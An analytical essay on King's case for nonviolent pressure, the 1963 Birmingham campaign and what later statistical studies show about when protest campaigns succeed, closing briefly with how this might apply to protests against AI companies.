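Following Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, King held that a just law agrees with the moral law, and that any law which degrades human personality is unjust. This test will not persuade anyone who disagrees about what the moral law requires. His other tests are easier to apply. A law is unjust if a majority makes a minority obey it but is not bound by it. It is also unjust if it binds people who had no part in making it because they could not vote. He pointed out that in some Alabama counties Black people were a majority and not one was registered to vote. Finally, a law may be fair as written but unjust in use, as when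 a city uses a parade permit requirement to stop protests against segregation.

King added that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and lovingly and accept the penalty. He used this requirement to distinguish himself from segregationists who evaded the courts. Accepting jail shows that a protester is not acting for his own convenience and keeps the rest of the legal system intact. It doesn't show that the protester is right, since a sincere segregationist could also go to jail willingly.

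King's position was more awkward than the letter suggests. He mentions the charge of parading without a permit, but he had also defied a judge's order against demonstrations. In January, the clergymen had asked segregationists to obey such orders. King could say that the order, like the permit rule, was used unjustly, but then he was asking both sides to obey the courts only when the courts were right. His best defence is that Black Alabamians had almost no say in choosing the officials who wrote and enforced the rules.

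### Whether such pressure is legitimate in a democracy

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when citizens of a democracy may break the law. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. In his view, protesters address the majority by appealing to a sense of justice that most citizens already share, and by accepting punishment they show that they are sincere and respect the law in general. He had in mind a nearly just society, and he cited King's letter as a statement of a similar view.

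King gave good grounds for reading the campaign as an appeal to conscience. He wrote of laying his case "before the conscience of the local and the national community", and said that a person who accepts prison to arouse that conscience shows "the highest respect for law". But he also wrote that the organizers chose the Easter shopping season to bring "pressure to bear on the merchants", so the campaign relied on economic pressure as well as moral appeal.

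Later writers have emphasised this other side of King. In *Power for the Powerless* (2020), Alexander Livingston argues that in his last years King came to see mass civil disobedience as a way for powerless people to exert power. Guy Aitchison, in *Domination and Disobedience* (2018), defends coercive protest by people who have too little political power for an appeal to justice to succeed. Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that disobedience can be justified even when it is not civil in Rawls's sense, for example because it is secret or evasive. She also thinks that philosophers have relied on a tidied-up picture of the civil rights movement.

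The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because breaking the law differs from coercing someone. A march without a permit is illegal but may take nothing from anybody. A boycott is normally legal, though Alabama had prosecuted King for one in 1956, and it can cost a store owner a great deal of money. King used the march mainly to appeal to onlookers' consciences and the boycott mainly to put financial pressure on merchants. Rawls was explaining why citizens may break the law, so his account fits the march but is of little help with the boycott, for which Livingston and Aitchison are more useful.

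The boycott still faces a serious democratic objection. Suppose a town votes by 600 to 400 to build a road, and the 400 boycott the shops of the 600 until the council cancels the road. They have replaced a vote with a contest over who can bear losses for longer, which the rich will usually win. Anyone who defends coercive protest in general has to accept that the town's landowners are entitled to use it too.

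The objection fails if the 400 were not allowed to vote. A result of 600 to nil would then show only what the 600 wanted, and a boycott might be the town's first sign of what the other 400 thought. The situation in Alabama was close to this, so King's argument about voting justifies his pressure better than his argument about the moral law does. His case is also stronger because he was asking for rights that the Supreme Court had begun to recognise, and even a fair majority may not vote those away.

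King's stated aim also makes the pressure easier to defend. He wanted a crisis that would "open the door to negotiation", and forcing someone to negotiate is less of an imposition than dictating the terms. This defense is limited, though, because the merchants had already negotiated once, and King wanted them to keep their promises this time.

People who could vote and lost can't use King's argument from exclusion. They have to show that the majority is violating a basic right or, following Aitchison, that equal votes have not given them anything like equal power. The objection that protesters are overriding a vote has less force when they target a private business, for example by boycotting a department store, because nobody elects its owner. This was less clear-cut in Birmingham, where city ordinances required segregation and a merchant who gave in to the protesters might be breaking the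 law.

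## Who yielded in Birmingham in 1963, and why

King wrote from jail that Birmingham's leaders would not act without pressure. The merchants yielded in May 1963, but the city commissioners never did, and the President and Congress acted only later. Each group had different things to lose, so the pressure that moved one did not necessarily move the others.

### From the broken truce to King's arrest

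In the spring of 1962, Black college students in Birmingham organised a boycott of downtown stores, which Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963* treats as the catalyst for the protests a year later. At its height, the boycott cut downtown trade by as much as 40 per cent. The city commission retaliated by withdrawing $45,000 from a surplus-food programme that mainly served poor Black families. That September, the merchants promised to remove racial signs, but they broke the promise. They may not have acted purely in bad faith, because Connor told owners who took signs down that they would lose their business licences if they disobeyed the segregation ordinances.

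Fred Shuttlesworth, the minister who led the local movement, then invited King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), to help. The SCLC had just failed in Albany, Georgia, where it had tried to desegregate the whole city at once by pressuring politicians. In Birmingham only about a tenth of Black residents had registered to vote, so politicians had little to fear from them. According to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*, the new plan concentrated on the downtown stores, fair hiring, reopening the public parks and a biracial committee. King's colleague Wyatt Walker expected sit-ins and pickets to hurt the merchants, who would then press the commission to repeal the ordinances.

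The sit-ins began on 3 April. Supporters of the boycott patrolled downtown for six weeks and shamed Black shoppers into leaving. Shuttlesworth remembered them destroying a woman's $15 hat, so the campaign coerced some of the people it was meant to help.

On 10 April Connor obtained an injunction against the protests, and bail rose from $200 to $1,500 per person, which soon emptied the movement's funds. Two days later police arrested King and about 50 others. King stayed in jail until 20 April, and his arrest drew national attention. Profits began to fall at retail chains with stores in Birmingham, and their owners asked the Kennedy administration to intervene. But few local people would risk arrest, and the police mostly made polite arrests that gave reporters little to write about. By the end of April the campaign looked likely to fail, as the one in Albany had.

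### The young marchers

James Bevel, an SCLC organiser, proposed recruiting schoolchildren. He argued that families could bear a child's week in jail more easily than a parent's, because children had no wages to lose. King hesitated, but Bevel went ahead. On 2 May hundreds of children left school and marched towards City Hall in small groups, and the police arrested more than 600 of them. The youngest was reportedly eight. By evening the city was holding 1,200 protesters in a jail built for 900.

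Connor had no room for more prisoners, so the next day he tried to keep the marchers out of downtown. He ordered firemen to turn hoses on them at a pressure that could strip bark from a tree. Black onlookers threw rocks and bottles, and the police set dogs on the crowd. Photographs of the dogs and hoses ran on front pages across the country. President Kennedy sent Burke Marshall, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, to arrange talks, but at first neither the merchants nor the organisers would compromise.

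On 7 May about 3,000 protesters filled the downtown streets and stores. Some sat on the shop floors and sang, and others set off false fire alarms to keep the fire engines busy. Business stopped. By then the police had arrested about 2,500 people, and serving breakfast in the jail took four hours. The sheriff and the police chief told Marshall that they could control the city for only a few more hours. At four the next morning, white business leaders agreed to most of the protesters' demands.

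King suspended the marches but threatened to resume them at 11 a.m. on 9 May if there was no settlement. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, Marshall had earlier persuaded him to stop without any real concessions, but Shuttlesworth held out for something more definite.

### What the merchants signed

The two sides signed an agreement on 10 May. Sidney Smyer, a property dealer and president of the Chamber of Commerce, led the white side through a committee of 100 business leaders, twelve of them Black. Realtime1960s' *Tentative Agreement Reached in Birmingham* lists the movement's demands as they stood on 8 May, and Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* gives the written terms. The old commissioners had refused to give up office to Boutwell and his new council, so several deadlines were counted from the court order that would decide who governed the city.

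| Demand on 8 May | Written terms of 10 May |
|---|---|
| Desegregate lunch counters and other facilities in downtown stores | Fitting rooms within 3 days of the end of demonstrations; signs on washrooms and drinking fountains removed within 30 days of the court order; a lunch-counter programme begun within 60 days of it |
| Hire and promote Black workers in stores and industries | A programme of better jobs to continue, with at least one sales person or cashier within 60 days of the court order |
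| Drop all charges against demonstrators | Nothing |
| A biracial committee to set a timetable for schools and parks | A committee on racial problems and employment within 15 days of the end of demonstrations, to work with Black residents on jobs |

Realtime1960s' *Full Agreement Reached in Birmingham* reports that white negotiators promised only to recommend that the city drop charges against 2,400 people. They could not promise more because the accord bound business and civic leaders but not city officials, as the New York Times pointed out in a report quoted by The 60s at 50's *Tuesday, April 2* (2013). At the Kennedy administration's urging, trade unions raised $237,000 to bail out the prisoners.

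King publicly described larger concessions. Barnett Wright quotes him as saying that the stores would desegregate in stages within 90 days and would hire and promote Black workers without discrimination. Smyer later said that a single Black clerk would satisfy the agreement. Some of King's critics accused him of settling for vague promises, but the promise about clerks was precise.

### What a shop stood to lose

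In *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010), the political scientist Joseph Luders explains such outcomes by two costs. The disruption cost is what a target loses while a protest continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand. In the simplest version of the model, the target concedes when it expects the disruption cost to exceed the concession cost.

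A hypothetical department store sells $100,000 of goods a week, three quarters to white customers and a quarter to Black customers. After paying for the goods it keeps 30 cents of each dollar, or $30,000. Rent, wages and other fixed costs take $25,000, leaving a profit of $5,000. If a boycott keeps away four fifths of its Black customers, sales fall by $20,000. The store saves the cost of the unsold goods but still has to pay its rent and staff, so it loses $6,000 of income and its weekly profit becomes a $1,000 loss.

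If the owner desegregates, his Black customers return, but some white customers may leave. If a tenth of them leave, he loses $7,500 in sales and $2,250 in income each week, much less than the boycott costs him, so he should give in. If 30 per cent leave, he loses $6,750 in income a week and should hold out. He breaks even at just under 27 per cent. The 30 cents he keeps from each dollar of sales doesn't affect this comparison, because it applies equally to Black and white customers' spending. But with a profit margin of only 5 per cent, he can't hold out for long.

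The owner also has to guess how long each loss will last. If he expects the boycott to collapse within four weeks, he expects waiting to cost him $24,000. If he expects a tenth of his white customers to stay away for a year after he desegregates, he expects conceding to cost him $117,000. A boycott can therefore fail because the owner does not believe it will last, even when it costs the store more each week than desegregation would.

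Connor's threat to take away licences made conceding far more expensive, since a store without a licence can't sell anything. But if all the large stores desegregated together, white customers who objected would have nowhere else to shop downtown, which gave the merchants a good reason to bargain as a group. In May, the crowds kept white shoppers away too. If half the white customers of our invented store stay at home, its disruption cost rises from $6,000 to $17,250 a week.

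Luders thinks that most white Southerners had less to lose by conceding than their opinions would suggest. They preferred segregation, but few gained much from segregated lunch counters, and few joined any sustained resistance. If he is right, a merchant who judged by what his customers said about integration would have overestimated how many would stop shopping at his store.

Luders's full model predicts four responses, which Turner and De Fazio set out in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. A target facing high disruption costs and low concession costs accommodates the movement, and one facing the reverse resists it. When both costs are high, the target vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. When both are low, it follows local custom. The Birmingham merchants vacillated in 1962, when they took signs down and put them back up. They accommodated the movement in May 1963,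 when the disruption was worse and a friendlier city government was on its way.

Turner and De Fazio object that the model leaves out emotion and ideology. They applied it to Northern Ireland in 1968, where it predicted that the home affairs minister, William Craig, would vacillate under pressure from both civil rights marchers and loyalists. Instead he resisted throughout and lost his post. One could count the pain of conceding as a concession cost for Craig, but then the model could explain any refusal. It is better to look, as Luders does, for targets' own estimates of their costs in letters, interviews and internal papers, because we can then check the costs before we look at the outcome.

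### City officials, Kennedy and Congress

The city commissioners conceded nothing, and Art Hanes, the outgoing mayor, called Smyer's committee "weak-kneed quisling traitors". The commissioners had no sales to lose to a boycott, and their white voters would have punished a concession more than a disturbance. The mass arrests strained the police and the jail, but Connor responded with more force.

The commissioners lost power anyway, mostly for other reasons. According to EBSCO, Smyer and other business moderates had campaigned in 1962 to replace the commission with a mayor and council, which they saw as the best way to remove Connor. Wright adds that Smyer had been embarrassed at a Rotary convention in Tokyo when a Japanese newspaper printed a picture of a mob beating the Freedom Riders, who were testing desegregation on interstate buses. So Smyer, the white side's leading negotiator, already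 thought segregationist violence was bad for the city before King arrived.

The courts ruled for the new council, which took office on 23 May. By July it had repealed most of the segregation ordinances and reopened the parks, and Boutwell had appointed a biracial committee. The city had still not hired any Black police officers or firefighters. The council probably gave up little by repealing the ordinances, because on 20 May the Supreme Court had overturned the convictions of students who sat in at Birmingham lunch counters in 1960, on the ground that a city ordinance had required the segregation.

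Kennedy had more to lose whether or not he backed a strong civil rights law. He needed Southern Democrats to pass his other bills and to win re-election, and such a law would put their support at risk. But Birmingham was embarrassing him abroad, where the Soviet Union devoted up to a quarter of its news broadcasts to the story, and business owners were worried and asking for help. He began cautiously by sending Marshall to mediate, and his officials urged national companies to desegregate voluntarily. Then, on 11 June, he announced on television that he would ask Congress to ban segregation in places open to the public. In Luders's terms, he vacillated and then accommodated.

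The violence that followed the settlement may have mattered as much to Kennedy as the protests. On the night of 11 May, bombs damaged the motel where King had been staying and the home of his brother, A. D. King. Thousands of Black residents rioted, burned buildings and attacked the police, and Kennedy put Army units near the city on alert. Bhamwiki argues that the prospect of widespread rioting, more than sympathy for the children, led the administration to push for a law. If so, Kennedy was responding partly to a threat that King had never made, and King had returned to the city to calm the unrest.

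Members of Congress stood to lose votes rather than sales. Southern senators had strong reasons to resist, and they held up the civil rights bill for 75 days by refusing to end debate. Many other members had few segregationist voters and risked looking indifferent to what their constituents had seen on television. In June 1964 the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the debate, and President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July.

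The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hotels, restaurants and employment throughout the country, whereas Smyer's committee had promised only to hire one Black clerk and desegregate some lunch counters. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, Birmingham desegregated completely only after the Supreme Court upheld the Act in cases including one that involved a local restaurant, Ollie's Barbecue. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, denied that Birmingham was the main cause of the law and credited the Freedom Rides, the integration of the University of Mississippi and the campaigns against school segregation.

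### The dispute over the boycott and the cameras

The sociologist Aldon Morris argued in a 1993 article that the Birmingham protesters won through disruption. He held that the boycott, sit-ins and mass marches brought the local economy and public order close to collapse, and that police violence did not decide the result. His earlier book explained how Black churches and local organisations made such protests possible. As Understanding Society's *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023) summarises his argument, organisers turned resources their communities already had into power they could use in a conflict. *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (Morris 1999) credits mass nonviolent direct action with ending legal segregation in the South.

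The historian Kevin Young, in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* (2024), also argues that the movement won by hurting white business owners. He reports that Birmingham's businesses lost millions of dollars in sales in five weeks. King's adviser Andrew Young later said that "the dynamics would have taken effect without Bull Connor and the dogs". Smyer said in May 1963, "I'm still a segregationist", which makes him a clear example of coercion without persuasion.

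Other accounts give more weight to the violence and to the federal government. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, the city's violent response forced the federal government to intervene. EBSCO's *Birmingham March* attributes the failure in Albany to its police chief, Laurie Pritchett, who held back white mobs and so prevented the clashes that would have attracted reporters. But the SCLC had also changed its target since Albany, from politicians to merchants, so comparing the two cities can't show whether Connor's dogs or the choice of target made the difference.

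The dates give some support to Morris. The merchants settled after the crowds of 7 May had closed downtown, not when the photographs appeared on 4 May. However, a month of boycott and sit-ins had not been enough to make them settle, and the violence probably helped produce the crowds. David Vann, a white lawyer who took part in the talks, said that the photographs instantly united Black residents behind King.

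Morris's explanation works better for the merchants than for the federal government. A senator from Oregon lost nothing when a Birmingham store lost its Easter trade, but he and his voters could see what the police were doing. Kevin Young claims that once the executives decided to integrate, they made the politicians go along. This overstates the executives' influence, since the commissioners denounced the agreement and left office without accepting it.

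### Objections made in 1963

Many people who wanted desegregation opposed the campaign. The editor of the city's Black newspaper, the Birmingham World, called the protests "wasteful and worthless" and told Black residents to use the courts. A. G. Gaston, who owned the motel where King stayed, thought Boutwell deserved more time. But he stopped negotiating with Vann when he saw from his window the hoses knocking children down.

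The use of children drew more criticism. Attorney General Robert Kennedy said that a hurt or dead child was "a price that none of us can afford to pay". Malcolm X, then the spokesman of the Black Muslims, said that "real men don't put their children on the firing line" and denounced the tactic on 10 May. Walker replied that children would learn more from five days in jail than from five months in a segregated school.

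Walker's answer is too glib, because the children also faced dogs and hoses. Bevel's point about wages is stronger, since a whole family could go hungry if the father lost his job. But it also means that the organisers sent children because adults had found the risk of marching too high. A seventeen-year-old can understand such a risk and decide to take it, but an eight-year-old can't. The organisers could have turned the youngest away without losing many marchers.

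The charge that the campaign provoked violence depends partly on what its planners intended. Walker later said he had expected the opposition to do something that would attract the media and win national sympathy. The Encyclopedia of Alabama denies that the original strategy called for violent confrontation. It points out that filling the jails had not worked in Albany, and that the Kennedy administration had given the movement no reason to expect help. It says Walker and King began to aim for media coverage only after reporters recorded a police dog attacking a protester in April. In both accounts, the organisers knew by May what Connor might do and marched anyway. King's analogy of the robbed man doesn't help an organiser decide how many injuries to accept in order to desegregate a lunch counter.

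The bombings raise a similar difficulty. That September, Klansmen bombed the church where the young marchers had gathered, killing four girls. The city's public schools had begun to integrate under a court order that month, and Birmingham had suffered dozens of racist bombings before King came, so the attack was not simply a response to his campaign. Still, the settlement plainly did not end the hatred. The bombers were not party to the merchants' agreement to serve Black customers.

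### From persuasion to coercion

In *Protest at Selma* (1978), the historian David Garrow argued that King's strategy moved from nonviolent persuasion to nonviolent coercion. Garrow says King at first hoped to change the hearts of segregationists, but the SCLC had given that up by 1965. It chose Selma, Alabama, for its voting rights campaign because the local sheriff, Jim Clark, was likely to attack peaceful marchers, causing national outrage that would make Congress act. On 7 March state troopers and Clark's men beat marchers at the Edmund Pettus Bridge. President Johnson asked for a voting rights law eight days later and signed it in August.

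Garrow is right that the SCLC chose its opponents more deliberately after Albany, but King already accepted coercion in 1955, when he told the first mass meeting in Montgomery that they would have to use its tools. In Birmingham he timed the boycott for Easter. Selma is also a doubtful example of coercion, because the marchers withheld nothing that Congress needed. They endured violence in front of cameras, which persuaded many viewers, who then put pressure on their representatives. Judged by what the protesters withheld, the Birmingham boycott was more coercive than the Selma march, although it came two years earlier.

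King moved towards coercion in his last year. In lectures broadcast in late 1967 and published as *The Trumpet of Conscience*, he said that protest now needed "a force that interrupts [society's] functioning at some key point". He planned to bring some 3,000 poor people of all races to Washington to demand jobs or a guaranteed income. They would lobby first and, if Congress refused, disrupt the capital through mass civil disobedience. He presented civil disobedience as an alternative to rioting, saying it could last longer and would not destroy the city.

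King was murdered on 4 April 1968, before the campaign began. His colleagues built a camp near the Lincoln Memorial in May, but the police cleared it in June, and Congress granted very little. Even if King had lived, the campaign would have had a harder target than Birmingham's merchants. Jobs or incomes for all poor Americans would have cost billions of dollars a year, and unemployed people had no labor and little spending to withhold.

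The strike King was supporting when he died had more leverage over its opponent. Some 1,300 Black sanitation workers in Memphis stopped collecting the city's rubbish in February, and on 16 April the city recognised their union and agreed to raise their pay. King's murder and the riots that followed had greatly increased the pressure on the city by then, so we can't say whether the strike would have won without them.

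## What studies of many campaigns show

King's case for pressure rested on two claims: that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, and that nonviolent pressure can make them do so. Montgomery and Birmingham can't establish either claim, partly because people remember them because they ended well. Researchers have since compared hundreds of cities, counties and campaigns, including many that failed. Nearly all of this work tests the second claim, because studies of protests leave out groups that nobody protested against.

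### Sit-ins at Southern lunch counters

On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By mid-April, students had done the same in more than 60 cities. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) examines whether these sit-ins made shops desegregate. It covers 334 Southern and border cities, 66 of which had a sit-in before 15 April. No Southern city opened its lunch counters until Nashville did on 11 May, so the protests came before the desegregation they were meant to explain. By the end of 1961, according to lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), 90 of the 334 cities had at least one desegregated lunch counter.

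Students might have protested where white people were readier to give way, so Biggs and Andrews adjusted for the strength of local civil rights groups, the vote for segregationist candidates, Black incomes, the number of Black college students and many other factors. After these adjustments, a sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by five would raise a 10 per cent chance of desegregation to about 36 per cent, not 50.

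The estimate was much the same when they compared cities only with others in the same state, and larger when they used another organisation's list of desegregated cities. It was weaker in one variant that left out a measure of Black workers' occupations. They had no usable survey of white opinion, so they used election results instead, and some of the apparent effect may come from differences they couldn't measure. In their data, a brief sit-in also counts the same as a month of mass protest, and a city counts as desegregated if one shop opened its counter.

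The pattern of success fits Luders's account of costs fairly well. Desegregation was more likely where Black residents had higher incomes and so could withhold more spending from businesses. An organised white segregationist group in the county reduced the odds of desegregation by five-sixths, and in four Deep South states no city in the sample had desegregated by the end of 1961. A large local NAACP branch made desegregation more likely but had no such effect on sit-ins. In most cities established leaders negotiated, while the students who had caused the disruption stayed out of the talks.

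This is the best evidence that nonviolent coercion works, because it covers many similar targets and includes campaigns that failed. But those targets were shops that already sold goods to the people they refused to seat.

### What protest did to votes and attitudes

Sit-ins put direct pressure on business owners, but protesters could reach most white Americans only through the news. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied whether Black-led protests changed how people voted for president between 1964 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest of some size took place within 100 miles during the two years before an election. In his main models, nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, and violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

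Riots might have broken out where white voters were already turning to the Republicans, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the riots that followed King's murder in April 1968. People riot less in the rain, and a wet week in April should not otherwise affect an election in November. He estimated that the riots reduced the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties at least 90 per cent white. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there was little rioting, made no detectable difference to the vote.

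The rain test applies only to violent protest, and because rain falls on whole regions at once, it gave Wasow far fewer independent comparisons than there were counties. His evidence that nonviolent protest gained votes comes from comparing counties that were similar on the things he could measure. He also simulated the 1968 election without the riots, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about three quarters of the simulations. But Wasow assumed that King was never murdered and changed only the votes lost to the riots, although King's murder must have affected the election in other ways too.

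The opinion polls Wasow collected show how quickly public attention can shift. In December 1962, about 5 per cent of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48 per cent did, and the figure then fell almost as quickly. A movement that gains attention this way has to get its law passed before that attention fades.

Nonviolent protest did not reliably win votes either. On average, the Poor People's Campaign of 1968 had no discernible effect on that year's congressional elections or those of 1970, and in the South its protests were associated with a lower Democratic vote.

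Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, used surveys of more than 150,000 people to argue that the protests had a lasting effect on attitudes, which would matter more than a changed vote. Some 45 years later, white people living in counties that had seen civil rights protests in the early 1960s were more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action, and they expressed less racial resentment. This is consistent with King's hope of stirring the opponent's conscience, though the difference in support for affirmative action was only about two percentage points.

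Protest may not have caused this effect. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, pointed out that Mazumder had left out college education. Students were much more willing than other people to protest, and college towns tend to be liberal with or without protests. Adding education and some other county characteristics roughly halved the effect. In eight of nine tests it was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced a difference that size.

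Biggs and colleagues also criticized the record of protests for relying on the *New York Times* alone. The newspaper had reported no civil rights protest in 20 of the 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960. Their own estimates still leaned slightly towards a lasting effect, so they have not ruled one out, but campaigners should not plan on changing the views of their opponents' grandchildren.

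### Campaigns against governments

The most quoted figures on nonviolence come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Almost all of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. They had defined a campaign as a series of "repetitive, durable, organized, and observable events" directed at a target. They sorted each campaign by its main method and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. They argued that this was because far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed band, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to win over officials and soldiers.

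Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran their calculations and reproduced the numbers, but in three of the eight main models the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant. He also suspected that the list of campaigns was incomplete in a way that favoured nonviolence. Historians tend to record a failed armed rebellion because people died in it, whereas a peaceful movement that fizzles out may leave little trace. An earlier critic had named 13 missing South American campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

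Dworschak tested how much this might matter by adding invented failed campaigns, modelled on real ones, to the data for the fullest model that still showed an effect. That model covered only 134 campaigns because information on the others was missing. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

This objection is limited because the model held the number of participants constant, and nonviolence is supposed to work by drawing more participants. When Dworschak removed that number from the model, failed campaigns missing from the data mattered less, but the result became vulnerable to unmeasured causes. He concluded that the statistics do not settle whether nonviolence works better than violence, and he did not claim that nonviolence fails.

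Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, counted the cases again, adding nineteenth-century campaigns and others he thought the original list had missed. He also separated unarmed violence, such as rioting, from armed struggle.

| Type of campaign in Anisin's recount | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 48% |
| Unarmed violence | 61% |
| Unarmed violence in reaction to the state | 60% |
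| Fully violent | 30% |

These figures don't show that a movement would do best to throw some stones, as Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) explained in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*. Anisin classed Madagascar's campaign of 1991–93 as unarmed violence, for example, but news agencies reported rock-throwing in only 2 per cent of its 147 events. Large movements are also more likely to win, more likely to include someone who throws a stone, and more likely to have a reporter there when it happens. Size could therefore produce both the violence and the victory. The same reasoning weakens Chenoweth and Stephan's original claim, as Onken and colleagues admit, since movements may choose nonviolence because they have enough support to draw large crowds.

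Even in Anisin's recount, nonviolent campaigns did considerably better than armed ones. The dispute isn't quite relevant to Niebuhr's argument, though, because it compares two kinds of pressure, and every campaign on the list had already given up on persuasion alone.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that 51 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 1900 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. For campaigns since 2010, the success rate was below 34 per cent for nonviolent ones and 8 per cent for violent ones. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab states that mass movements for democracy have lost in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010, though this figure covers a different set of movements.

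Chenoweth blamed the decline mostly on the movements themselves, though governments may also have learned how to divide and discredit protesters. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the country's population at its peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Newer movements also rely too much on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and mass disobedience. In Case's terms, they display their discontent without withholding much. If Chenoweth is right, the decline partly supports Niebuhr's view, since a government can outlast protesters who go back to work after a demonstration.

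### Radical flanks

Members of a movement seldom agree on how far to go, and the moderates usually worry that the radicals will damage the whole movement. A radical flank effect is an increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its most extreme wing.

The worry has some basis. Wasow cites experiments in which people who learned of extreme protest tactics became less willing to support the movement that used them. But Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported in 2022 that when people read about two groups in the same movement, radical tactics by one group could increase support for the other, which looked more reasonable by contrast. These findings are compatible, because someone who dislikes protesters for blocking a road can think better of those handing out leaflets as a result.

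Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, provided a test outside the laboratory when it disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Researchers surveyed the same people before and after the disruption. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental group. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no comparison group of people who had not heard the news, and a United Nations climate summit was going on at the same time. The surveys also measured only sympathy for an organisation, and that sympathy did not stop any oil project.

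Armed flanks look worse than unarmed ones. Among 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from the same data that Chenoweth and Stephan used, an armed struggle alongside a campaign did not improve its chances and was associated with lower participation, a serious drawback if numbers are the main strength of nonviolent movements. The evidence that a radical flank can help concerns only groups that use tactics like blocking roads, not groups that plant bombs, though both are called "radical".

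### Concessions that nobody seemed to force

These findings don't measure how often privileged groups yield when nobody presses them. The lunch-counter data come closest. Of the 334 cities, 66 had a sit-in in the early spring of 1960 and 268 did not. By the end of 1961, 90 cities had desegregated, so at least 24 of them had no early sit-in. The number was at most 67, because more than a third of the cities with sit-ins had desegregated by August 1960. So between 9 and 25 per cent of the cities without an early sit-in desegregated a counter within two years.

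"Seldom" seems a fair word for that, and it may even overstate how often cities desegregated voluntarily, because these cities were under pressure too. Some had protests later, and any shop owner could read about Greensboro. Biggs and Andrews found that sit-ins in nearby cities made desegregation more likely, which may explain why Orlando desegregated with very little protest of its own. They suggest that some owners acted to head off trouble.

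Desegregation in one city also made it more likely in nearby cities, at least until the spring of 1961. The nearby example may have reassured shop owners more than it threatened them. An owner who saw that shops there had served everyone and kept their white customers would have learned that conceding would lose him less business than he had feared.

Britain's abolition of slavery is a more famous possible example of a voluntary concession. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades, which was expensive and led to the deaths of many sailors. In a 1999 study of the naval campaign, Kaufmann and Pape thought it ran against Britain's material interests and attributed it to religious reformers at home, whose support governments sometimes needed in Parliament.

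Whether this refutes King depends on whom we count as the privileged group. The slave owners of the Caribbean fit his rule, since they resisted until Parliament overruled them and paid them £20 million in compensation. British taxpayers come closer to an exception, because they bore that cost to free people who had little power to make them do so. Abolitionists had spent decades trying to win them over with petitions, pamphlets and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Yet a great slave revolt in Jamaica, less than two years before the vote of 1833, had shown that keeping slavery would be expensive too. Persuasion seems to be a large part of why Britain passed a law that coerced the planters.

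Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. The elites could have promised the poor more generous spending instead, but the poor would have expected them to break the promise once the danger had passed, much as Birmingham's merchants put their signs back up. Giving people the vote made the promise harder to break. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which followed serious riots, fits this account.

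Other cases fit it less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after large petitions, when nobody expected them to overthrow the government. Lizzeri and Persico proposed in 2004 that many members of the elite stood to gain from a larger electorate, because it pushed politicians to spend on services such as sanitation instead of favours for a few. If so, the elite was neither forced to give up its privilege nor generous in doing so, because it no longer much wanted it.

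Suppose a member of the House of Lords votes for reform in 1832. He thinks it just, but he also knows that rioters burned part of Bristol the previous autumn. Nobody has threatened him, and he may not know which consideration moved him. If we treat every distant chance of unrest as pressure, no concession is voluntary and King's claim becomes true by definition. But we will often mistake fear for kindness if we look only for spoken threats. We need to know how he would have voted had Bristol been quiet. Private letters can sometimes help us find out, as can comparing places close to the unrest with places far from it, as Biggs and Andrews did. Most famous reforms were decided by one vote in one Parliament, so we can't make that comparison for them.

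### What carries over to a few companies

As a target of protest, an AI company is more like a chain of lunch counters than a dictatorship, so the rate at which campaigns topple governments is a poor guide to whether a protest against such a company would succeed. Those campaigns won when soldiers refused to fire or when a noticeable part of the population stopped work. A company has no soldiers, but it does need its staff's work.

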